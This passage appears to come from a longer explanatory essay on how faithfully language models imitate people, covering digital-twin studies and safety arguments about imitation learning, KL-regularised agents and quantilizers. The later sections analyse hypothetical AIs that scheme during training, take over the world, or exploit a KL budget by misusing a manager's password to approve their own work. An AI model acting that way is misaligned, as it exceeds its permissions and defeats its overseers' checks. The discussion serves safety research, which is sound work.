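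A different test, in Huang, Sun and colleagues' *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025), does check the probabilities. The researchers told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was a particular number, such as 4. They asked about each number 200 times, starting a new conversation each time. If a person really thinks of a number and answers honestly, the ten probabilities of a yes add up to 1.

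For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05, because they said no to almost everything. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had no number in mind. But an imitator with no number in mind would also get a sum of 1 if it said yes to each number as often as people do. The low sums therefore show that most of these models, from 2024 and early 2025, did not match a person's probabilities even for a single answer, which is a worse failure for imitation. For the same reason, Llama 3.1 8B's sum of 0.98 doesn't show that it had chosen a number. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 for the numbers 1 to 10, more than half of it from the number 7. Its sum was 2.18 for the numbers 1 to 3 and 0.005 for 1 to 40.

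Huang and colleagues also had models choose an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing its size, weight and other properties with those of other objects. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o answered all the questions without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. When the researchers told GPT-4o which object it had chosen and gave it the correct rankings, that share rose only to 27.5%. The lack of a stored object therefore can't be the only cause of the contradictions.

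A model's written reasoning can determine its choice before the model states it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, interrupted a model's reasoning at many points as it moved through a grid and made it choose a direction immediately. Its preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, long before it stated a decision. When they moved a piece of reasoning from one decision to another, the forced choice followed the moved text. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning can therefore make a random choice once and stick to it.

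### Characters that drift

In a long conversation, a language model may not keep the character that developers assigned it at the start. In a 2024 experiment, Li and colleagues had copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that the model departed significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues suggested that this happens because the opening instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows.

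This kind of drift is consistent with how a language model is defined. The model predicts each token from all the text in its context window, and the description of the character may be only a few lines of that text. Everything the model has written since is also evidence about who is speaking. If it writes a line that the character would not, a different speaker becomes more probable, and the next line may stray further.

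*SPASM* (2026) measures drift without disturbing the conversation. Before each turn, the researchers give the same model the conversation so far in a separate call and ask it a fixed set of questions about the character. They compare the answers with those from the beginning and never add them to the main conversation. Like the Hangman test, this method uses a branch of the conversation to find out something the main transcript doesn't show.

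How far a model drifts from its usual assistant character depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures this drift inside the network, along a direction that separates the assistant character from others. For each subject, another model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models tested drifted only slightly when the subject was coding or writing, but much further when the user was working through emotional problems or discussing whether AI systems are self-aware.

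Training on a person's own words may work better than describing the person in a prompt. *Point of Order* (2025) simulated speakers at civic meetings and scored how recognisable each speaker was early and late in a long run. On one set of meetings, the score fell by between 0.38 and 0.45 for GPT models given only a prompt, and changed by between −0.03 and +0.13 for models further trained on the speakers' words.

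Most of these measurements compare a model with its own starting point. But people also change during conversations, and someone who has talked about a bereavement for an hour may sound different than they did at first. A faithful imitator should drift as much as the person would, so zero drift is not always the right target.

### Less random on its own words

Chatbots also go through post-training, in which developers train a model on selected answers or reward it for good ones. This stage usually trains only the assistant's side of the conversation. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that post-trained models predict the next token with much more certainty when continuing their own text.

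Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens are plausible. Across model families, measured entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. For Llama 3.1 70B after post-training, the median was 0.02 nats in its own replies and 1.74 nats on web pages, equivalent to choosing among 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely tokens, respectively.

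Web pages differ from chatbot replies in many ways, so a better comparison uses answers to the same 20 questions by five post-trained models. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This can't be because one model's answers are easier to predict, since all five models would then have had their lowest entropy on the same answers. The pretrained version of Llama, given the same texts, did not have lower entropy on its own family's answers. The gap between a model's entropy on its own answers and on other models' answers was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of about 70 billion parameters and close to zero for those of about 2 billion.

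Asvin G. and Lindsey also compared versions of one model, OLMo 3 32B, from successive stages of training. The pretrained version showed no effect. After training on example answers, the effect appeared only when the text was in the assistant's part of the conversation. Training on preferences between answers extended the effect to text elsewhere, and training with rewards for correct answers increased it further.

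These results are evidence against the claim that chatbots sample from a human distribution. Pretraining aims for this, but post-training rewards answers for being good rather than for matching how often people give them. The resulting model's randomness also depends on whether the text it is continuing is its own output.

Asvin G. and Lindsey gave pretrained and post-trained models eight open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and drew 50 answers to each. The post-trained model's answers were less varied, covering fewer subjects than the pretrained model's on every request. Suppose people choose among ten foods equally often, while a model picks one of them 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Every answer is one that a person might give, but the total variation distance between the two distributions of choices is 0.81.

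The post-trained model also seems to settle on a subject before writing its first word. The researchers let it choose a food, then replaced its stored processing of that request with its processing of a request about haggis. The model then reported that someone else had written the beginning of its answer. Such swaps worked for all eight requests.

This only appears to contradict the twenty-questions account, which was about pretrained models. By Shkolnikov's argument, anything the model settles before it draws its first token is the same in every run with the same prompt. The model could therefore imitate someone who has preferred red since childhood without writing that preference down. To imitate someone who tosses a coin at the start of each conversation, it would have to write the result down somewhere, because the result has to vary between runs.

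Post-training also seems to make models worse at predicting people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites tests on the Psych-201 behavioural dataset in which post-training made models match human behaviour less closely, across model families. Giving a chatbot a description of a person did not improve its predictions for that person.

### Agents built from interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to imitate named individuals. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 Americans, asking about their lives and opinions. To imitate one of them, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told it to answer as that person. The people and their agents then took the same surveys and played the same economic games, and the people repeated them two weeks later.

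The second round matters because people don't always repeat their own answers. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, participants gave the same answer both times in 81.25% of cases. The agents agreed with the participants' first answers in 68.85% of cases. Dividing one by the other gives the figure that made the study famous:

68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

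The agents predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers, which does not mean the agents were right 85% of the time. Agents that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71.

The ratio depends heavily on the score possible without knowing anything about the person. Park and colleagues later revised the paper using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An agent given both the interview and the participant's answers to other survey questions agreed with the participant 72.8% of the time, while participants' own answers were consistent 79.5% of the time. Always giving the most common answer to each question would score 59.3%.

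| Method | Agreement | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the way from commonest answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

A method that treats everyone alike already gets a ratio of 0.75. The agents' 92% covers two-thirds of the gap between 0.75 and 1, so they did learn a good deal about individuals, but not as much as the 92% figure alone suggests.

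An agent can also score above the retest figure, so that figure is not a true ceiling. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. Their two answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An imitator with the same probabilities also matches them 68% of the time, so its ratio is 1. But an agent that always says yes matches them 80% of the time, so its ratio is 1.18. An agent can therefore raise its ratio by removing the person's randomness, which a faithful imitator would keep. The participants may also have remembered some of their first answers, which could make them more consistent than people answering afresh.

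Giving the model more information about a participant did not improve its predictions in the economic games, where players make choices such as how much money to share. In the revised version, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29 with the interview and survey and 0.27 with the demographic facts. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own retest error was 0.21. People's accounts of themselves may not reveal how they act when money is at stake.

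*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the study compared recorded answers on questionnaires and tasks. The study did not test whether a friend could tell the agent from the person in conversation, or whether the two stay alike as the person changes.

### Digital twins

Park and colleagues restrict access to individual answers to protect participants' privacy. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar dataset that anyone can use. Over several weeks, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their personalities, abilities, finances and opinions. The researchers put most of each person's answers into a language model's prompt to make a "digital twin", then tested the twin on the remaining 88 questions, which participants answered twice.

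For a yes-or-no question, the accuracy is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. For a numerical answer, it is

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of possible answers

The twins' accuracy was 71.72%, about 0.88 times the participants' retest accuracy of 81.72%. But random guessing was 59.17% accurate, which is already 0.72 times the retest accuracy. The twins' improvement over random guessing was 56% of the difference between random guessing and the retest accuracy.

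In some tasks the twins hardly differed from one another. When choosing between two lotteries, people were split but every twin chose the safer one. In a task where the best strategy was to always bet on the more likely outcome, all the twins did so, compared with about 30% of the people. Another task was a choice between a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing the patient and a flu with a 10% chance of killing them. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did.

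For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, such as whether a participant would share a news article. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 different amounts of information about each person.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
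| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The hundreds of extra answers had almost no effect on accuracy but did raise the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographic facts might predict 3 for both. With more information, it might predict 3 and 5. The average error is 1 point in both cases, but only the second set of predictions shows which person feels less in control. Even so, a correlation of 0.2 means that the twins were poor at ranking people. The highest correlation with other models and settings was 0.232.

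Their correlations compare different people's answers to the same question. Park and colleagues' first version instead compared one person's answers to different questions, which usually gives higher correlations. Most people agree more strongly with "honesty matters" than with "taxes are too low", so a twin based only on which opinions are popular would do well on that measure.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Less varied answers can score higher on the accuracy formula. Suppose people's answers to a question are spread evenly from 1 to 7 and a twin has no information about the person it is imitating. Its average accuracy is 0.71 if it always answers 4, but only 0.62 if it picks evenly at random from 1 to 7, even though picking at random gives each answer as often as people do.

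Park and colleagues' revised study had more encouraging results for individuals. Agents built from interviews and surveys agreed with the person they simulated 73% of the time, and with a simulation given no information about that person 64% of the time. The twins in Peng and colleagues' study were closer to the uninformed model than to the people. The newer model and the choice of questions may each explain part of the difference. The General Social Survey covers long-held attitudes that often come up in a life story, while many of Peng and colleagues' studies used new situations. Neither group's simulations showed the full variety of human answers.

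### One chess player at a time

Chess is an easier setting for imitating individuals, because many players have thousands of recorded games and the board shows most of what matters for a move. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2022) started with Maia, a network trained to predict the moves of human players in general, and trained a separate copy further on each player's games. Each copy predicted its own player's moves better than the general network did, and the copies could help identify who had played a set of anonymous games.

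This shows that a player's style differs measurably from the crowd's. But a model that sees only the current game can miss how a player's games relate to one another. If a player tosses a coin before each tournament to choose one opening for the whole tournament, the model will switch openings between games, like the memoryless imitator in the favourite-colour example.

### Right frequencies, wrong relations

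The same problem affects surveys. If a table has one row for each person and one column for each question, shuffling the answers within each column separately leaves the share of yes and no answers to every question unchanged. But it breaks the links between each person's answers, so a strong opponent of gun control may now also strongly support banning guns. A simulation can therefore match the frequency of every answer, and so have the right marginal distributions, but still have the wrong joint distribution.

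Language models tend to make the opposite error and relate answers too closely. Park and colleagues' revised study measured this on the General Social Survey:

| Measure | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between pairs of answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation of attitudes with political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

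Suppose an attitude and a political label each divide people evenly into two groups. The two then match for 63% of people at a correlation of 0.26, 69% at 0.38, and 79% at 0.57. The simulated public would contain too few conservatives with a liberal opinion and too few liberals with a conservative one, even if the overall number holding each opinion were right.

Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on the participants' own answers. It reduced most of these distortions further, and in the economic games its average error fell to 0.24, lower than any prompted agent's. But it got this lower error by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

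A model answering as one person can also get the relations between that person's answers wrong. Suppose Anna's answers to two questions, whether she is happy and whether most people can be trusted, depend on her mood. She says yes to each half the time, and her two answers on the same day match 90% of the time. Her mood two weeks later is unrelated to her mood on the first day, so she repeats each earlier answer half the time.

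An imitator answers each question in a separate context and says yes with probability 1/2. It agrees with each of Anna's answers half the time, as often as she agrees with herself, so its normalised accuracy is 1. But its answers to two questions match each other only half the time, because it samples a new mood for each question. A test can detect this only by comparing pairs of answers from the same day.

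## What safety arguments require of the definition

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (AI Magazine, November 2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not take total control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An advanced imitator should imitate humans well, so it should not do both of these things, which would make it easy to tell apart from any human.

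Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who claims the opposite needs a careful argument for every step, and they reject six such arguments. They don't extend their conclusion to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible. They advise regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term and to treat imitators more leniently. To follow this advice, regulators would need to know how closely a machine must match a human to count as a safe imitator.

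### How close is close enough

Suppose that over some long period a person would cause a catastrophe with probability 10⁻¹². The imitator is more likely to cause one, but otherwise has the same probabilities as the person. The distances between their transcripts are then:

| Chance that the imitator causes a catastrophe | Total variation | KL(person‖imitator) | KL(imitator‖person) |
|---|---|---|---|
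| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 nats | 0.02 nats |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 nats | 0.22 nats |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 13.1 nats |

An imitator can be hard to tell from the person before it causes a catastrophe, even though anyone can recognise the catastrophe afterwards. In the middle row, a judge who sees one transcript and must say whether it came from the person or the imitator will be right only 50.5% of the time. Ordinary training minimises KL(person‖imitator), and a divergence of 0.01 nats over a whole transcript would be too small to notice among the other errors.

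The reverse direction is more sensitive, but a limit of 0.1 nats on it still allows a catastrophe with a probability of almost 0.5%. A cap on the ratio of probabilities works much better. If no transcript is more than K times as probable under the imitator as under the person, the chance of a catastrophe is at most K × 10⁻¹². The theorems about online imitation assume a cap of this kind on each action.

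The imitator's choices also have to stay close to the human's over time. If each of a million copies independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, there is a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe on the first day.

It is harder to say on which histories the imitator has to be close to the human. One critic of the paper objected that we have no data on what a human would do with power over all of humanity, and that some people would surely use it to subjugate the rest. The critic still thought imitation was probably safe, but only because it seemed unlikely to give an AI that much power. Someone else replied that there would be many imitators and that none would become nearly all-powerful overnight. This may well be true, but it is a claim about the world the imitators would operate in and doesn't follow from their being good imitators.

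### Planners without human limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger (2019) pointed out that human decisions come partly from planning, so a good imitator of those decisions will probably contain a planner too. But the imitator is unlikely to learn the person's planner exactly. The person may look only a few years ahead, or may care about a goal only up to a point, and the imitator might learn to plan without these limits. This could give the imitator, but not the person, reasons to seek power. Krueger was unsure how much this matters. Small mistakes might be harmless, and designers could try to exclude models that plan.

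Cohen and Hutter answer a stronger version of the argument, in which the imitator pursues some goal optimally because "achieve X" is simpler to describe than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that the imitator has to fit the whole record. Even when people are very thorough, such as when they spend hours on the wording of a paper, they don't first take over the world to make sure of the result. A model that acts like a human in most situations but optimally in a few is more complicated than one that always acts like a human.

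Suppose the program for the unlimited planner is 20 bits shorter than the correct program, which models the person's own way of planning. The unlimited planner then starts with about a million times the weight. Each time the person makes a choice to which the unlimited planner gave half the probability that the correct program did, Bayes' rule halves that ratio. After twenty such choices the two programs have about equal weight, and after forty the correct program has about a million times the weight of the unlimited planner.

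But a recorded choice doesn't change the odds between the two programs if both give it the same probability. Someone who plans ten years ahead and someone who plans indefinitely far ahead might play the same chess moves in every recorded game. For Cohen and Hutter's reply to work, the recordings must include decisions that human limits affect, such as when a person stops revising a paper because it is good enough.

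### What happens inside the imitator

A definition based on output probabilities doesn't specify how the imitator computes them. Several arguments that Cohen and Hutter reject are about a part of the imitator with its own goals.

Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a very good predictor has to decide what to think about, and that the part making these decisions might try to seize more resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has never observed its choices having any effect outside the computation. The simplest model of those choices therefore covers only the computation up to the prediction, and gives the part no reason to act on the outside world.

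Another argument, adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is a version of the inner alignment problem. In it, part of the network has its own goals and imitates people perfectly only until training ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that some other part must be doing the imitating, so the scheming part can only approve its output. Something simpler could do that, so training should replace the scheming part. They admit that this reply depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive.

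A third argument, from a short story by Gwern Branwen, is that a language model might infer from its own recent text that it is a superintelligent AI in a story, and then take over the world as such a character would. Cohen and Hutter answer that the text still comes from a human author. Human authors can describe a takeover, but they can't write a plan that would work, so a model that imitates the author can't either. This answer requires the model to imitate the author, including the author's limited abilities, rather than the character.

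In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth (2025) also wants to build safe AI by imitating a person, but suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is not safe by default. One reason is that it can be harder to calculate the probability of someone's action than to act like them, as in the earlier example of the two primes. Training might therefore favour something more intelligent than the person, and we couldn't count on it to behave like the person in new situations.

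Wyeth's remedy is to give the imitator recordings of the person's brain activity as well. Conditional on these recordings, the person's next action would be much easier to predict. If the recordings were very recent, the imitator could read off a choice that the brain had already made, so the designers would supply older and older recordings as training went on. They would also have to include in the imitator's inputs everything in the surroundings that affects the person, or it would have to predict the outside world too.

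### Learning over years

People also change by learning, which the full-history policy πᵈ(a | h) already covers. If h contains five years of work as a chemist, the imitator should act like someone with five years' experience. In a 2025 discussion of one of Wyeth's proposals, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that imitation learning could ever achieve this. Wyeth answered that humans learn, so a good enough imitation of a human should learn too.

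Byrnes suggested a test using AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Suppose we stop its training when it reaches a rating of 2500, which is grandmaster level. We then train another network on recordings of AlphaZero at every stage so far, freeze that network's weights, and have it continue the improvement. Byrnes was confident that this second network would not reach 3500, although AlphaZero would by playing millions more games. Wyeth agreed about current methods, but thought that a future imitation learner could reach 3500 if it had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

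Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, restates the objection in terms of which candidates the imitator considers. An imitator that considered every program would eventually find AlphaZero's learning algorithm and run it. A transformer, the network behind most language models, has to reproduce the effects of millions of changes to AlphaZero's weights while its own weights stay fixed. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice. If so, realizability fails. On this view, a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not how Joe changes during the month, at least not in a way that would extend to years spent building a new field.

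Some readers replied that a language model can write notes and read them later, so it isn't limited to what it can work out in one pass through its layers. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't build on the ideas in the textbooks, because it would have to make sense of them from scratch for every token it writes. One reader thought reinforcement learning could get around this by teaching a model to write explanations suited to itself. According to Byrnes, nobody has run the experiment.

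After five years, an imitator that can't learn may act very differently from the person, but mostly because it is less capable. The danger comes from the obvious fix, which is to add a learning algorithm with a different objective, not from the inability to learn itself. The result is no longer purely an imitator, so Cohen and Hutter's argument does not cover it. Byrnes gave the example of a Pac-Man program that first imitates people who are nice to the ghosts and then learns to maximise its score, which would soon make it stop being nice to them.

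Wyeth would keep imitation as the only objective and use it to search a family of learning algorithms for the one that matches how the person learns. Byrnes asked why one couldn't then run a million copies of that person at 100 times normal speed to solve AI safety. Wyeth thought it might be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, and added that the right answer isn't even clear, since no human has lived that long. This means that πᵈ(a | h) has no agreed value for such a history.

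A copy would also drift from the original over time, as Wyeth acknowledges, so the designer has to decide whether the copy should imitate the person as they were on the day of copying or as they are now. In the second case, the copy has to keep learning from the original.

### An agent on a KL budget

Developers often use an imitator as the starting point for a more capable agent. For example, they often post-train language models using reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. The penalty is usually based on KL(agent‖base), where the base is the pretrained model's policy. A strict version sets a fixed limit on the total divergence over the agent's whole run.

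If the base were a trusted person's real policy, the budget would be a strong safeguard. The agent could never take an action that the person had no chance of taking, because the divergence would be infinite. Making an event certain requires a divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats, where p is the event's probability under the base. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent could not make an event certain if its probability under the base was below 1 in 22,026.

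In practice, the base is only a model of the person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the safeguard can then fail, even if the model is an ideal Bayesian mixture ξ. Training makes KL(person‖ξ) small, and the budget keeps KL(agent‖ξ) small, but KL(agent‖person) can still be infinite. Suppose the person never lies, while the model and the agent each lie once in a thousand answers. Then KL(person‖ξ) is 0.001 nats and KL(agent‖ξ) is zero, but KL(agent‖person) is infinite.

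An agent can exploit this. Suppose an office assistant gets a reward for every piece of work the manager approves, and its base is a model of a clerk who always submits work to the manager. The model has two candidates. The honest candidate always submits the work. The switching candidate does the same until the office network first fails, then uses the manager's password to approve everything itself. The switching candidate's program is 14 bits longer, so it has 1/16,384 of the honest candidate's weight.

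1. The network has never failed in the recordings. Both candidates have therefore predicted every recorded action equally well, and their relative weights have not changed.
2. The network fails. The mixture now gives using the password a probability of 1/16,385.
3. The agent uses the password, which costs ln(16,385), or 9.7 nats.
4. The mixture treats this action as though the clerk had taken it. The honest candidate gave it probability zero, so the switching candidate now has all the weight.
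5. Every later use of the password has probability 1 under the mixture and costs nothing.

The total KL penalty is 9.7 nats whether the agent misuses the password for a day or ten years, so a limit of 10 nats doesn't prevent it. Yet the mixture ξ models the clerk very well by the usual measure, since KL(clerk‖ξ) is only 0.00006 nats. An imitator that sampled its actions from ξ would start misusing the password in only one such failure out of 16,385. The agent does it every time because it chooses its actions to get reward.

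Step 4 is the self-delusion that Ortega and Braun warned about. If the mixture ignored the agent's actions when updating its weights, each use of the password would add another 9.7 nats, and the agent could use it only once without exceeding the limit. But a mixture that ignores what it has already said can contradict itself, as the household imitator did about the weather.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for a mixture of all programs. For every program, the mixture contains a variant that behaves identically until some event E first occurs, then acts to get nearly as much reward as possible. Describing the event, the reward and a search for good plans makes the variant only Δ bits longer. Until E happens, the variants together have at least 2^−Δ of the mixture's weight. When E happens, the agent can therefore switch to a near-optimal plan with a penalty of at most Δ bits, however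 long the plan is and however safe the person was. Δ also includes the length of a number that depends on the history and the target reward and may be hard to estimate.

Longer recordings hardly help. They rule out events that have already happened, but there is always a simple event still to come, such as the trillionth step. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the recordings grow, the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can wait for such an event without using any of its budget by acting exactly like the base until then.

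A limit on total variation would be worse, even if the base were the person's real policy. With a limit of 0.05, an agent could put 5% of its probability on the plan with the highest reward, however unlikely the person would be to choose it.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and the unmodified model served as the base and also played the student. After each student reply, a separate program scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's design kept the agent within a total budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

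With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to stop saying anything. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. After the agent had gone silent, the model gave a high probability to further silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, it could not force complete silence, but it still used almost all its budget moving towards it.

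GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. Each figure is how often it chose the first of the two:

| | 20 nats vs base | 10 nats vs base | 20 nats vs 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 11.3% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| More complex or unpredictable | 4.0% | 29.0% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They infer that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text, even when it was within 10 nats of the model.

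They also doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total budget, which halved the nats per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the smaller budget per token might be expected to make the agent behave more like the base. Designers should therefore watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

The experiment used only seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned to get much reward. The agent's silence was unhelpful rather than dangerous. The experiment shows that an agent can accept a one-time penalty to switch a language model to a simple pattern, then follow that pattern with little further penalty. It doesn't test the theorem's claim that high-reward plans are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple whatever the reward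 is.

### From "wouldn't" to "mightn't"

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the mixture with the lowest probability that any of the top candidates assigns to each action, using the same top candidates as Cohen's earlier online imitator. If the person's true policy is among those candidates, this minimum is never higher than the person's own probability for the action. The agent's penalty for each action is then at least as large as it would be if the base were the person. So an agent that stays within its budget when the penalty is measured against the minimum also stays within that budget when it is measured against the person.

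They describe this as changing the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". The first rule allows an action if the model assigns some probability to the person taking it, whereas the second forbids the action if there is a serious chance that the person would never take it.

In the office example, the honest candidate assigns zero probability to using the password, so the minimum is also zero and no budget is large enough to allow it. The agent's other options depend on α, the threshold for the top set. If α is 0.001, the switching candidate is too improbable to be in the set, and the agent submits its work as usual. If α is 0.00001, both candidates are in the set. They disagree completely after the network fails, so the agent can neither submit the work nor use the password, and has to ask the clerk.

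This guarantee again requires realizability, and nobody knows how to compute the minimum for a large model. An ensemble of networks could stand in for the top candidates, but where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far an agent surpasses people.

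### Quantilizers

Another way to keep an optimiser near a person is the quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015). The announcement gives the example of an agent that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by score and samples from the best fraction q instead of taking the top one. The fraction is measured by probability under the base distribution, not by the number of actions. With q = 0.01, it chooses at random from the best 1% of what the base would do.

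Let B(a) be the probability of action a under the base, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer removes the lower-scoring actions and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so

Q(a) ≤ B(a) / q for every action a

Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does, which must never be negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over the actions:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a) c(a)

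The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base. With q = 0.01, the limit is 100 times, and it holds even if the designers don't know what the harm is. The bound covers only one choice. If a quantilizer makes ten choices in a row with q = 0.01, a harmful sequence can become up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as probable. To keep the factor at 100, the quantilizer has to choose a whole plan at once.

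If the base is only an estimate of the person, the bound refers to the harm that the estimate would do. Suppose the estimate is within a total variation distance δ of the person's real distribution, and the harm is never more than C. Then

expected harm ≤ (person's expected harm + δC) / q

The error term is also divided by q. In the office example, the clerk never misuses the password, so a quantilizer based on the real clerk never would either. But the Bayesian model assigns a probability of 1/16,385 to the plan of using the password from now on. This plan has the highest score, so a quantilizer based on the model chooses it with probability 0.6% if q is 0.01, and 61% if q is 0.0001. If q is below 1/16,385, it always chooses the plan.

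Using the minimum over the top candidates as the base restores the original bound if the true policy is among them. The quantilizer still has to divide by q, even when the minima add up to less than 1. If the minima add up to less than q, it has to ask the person.
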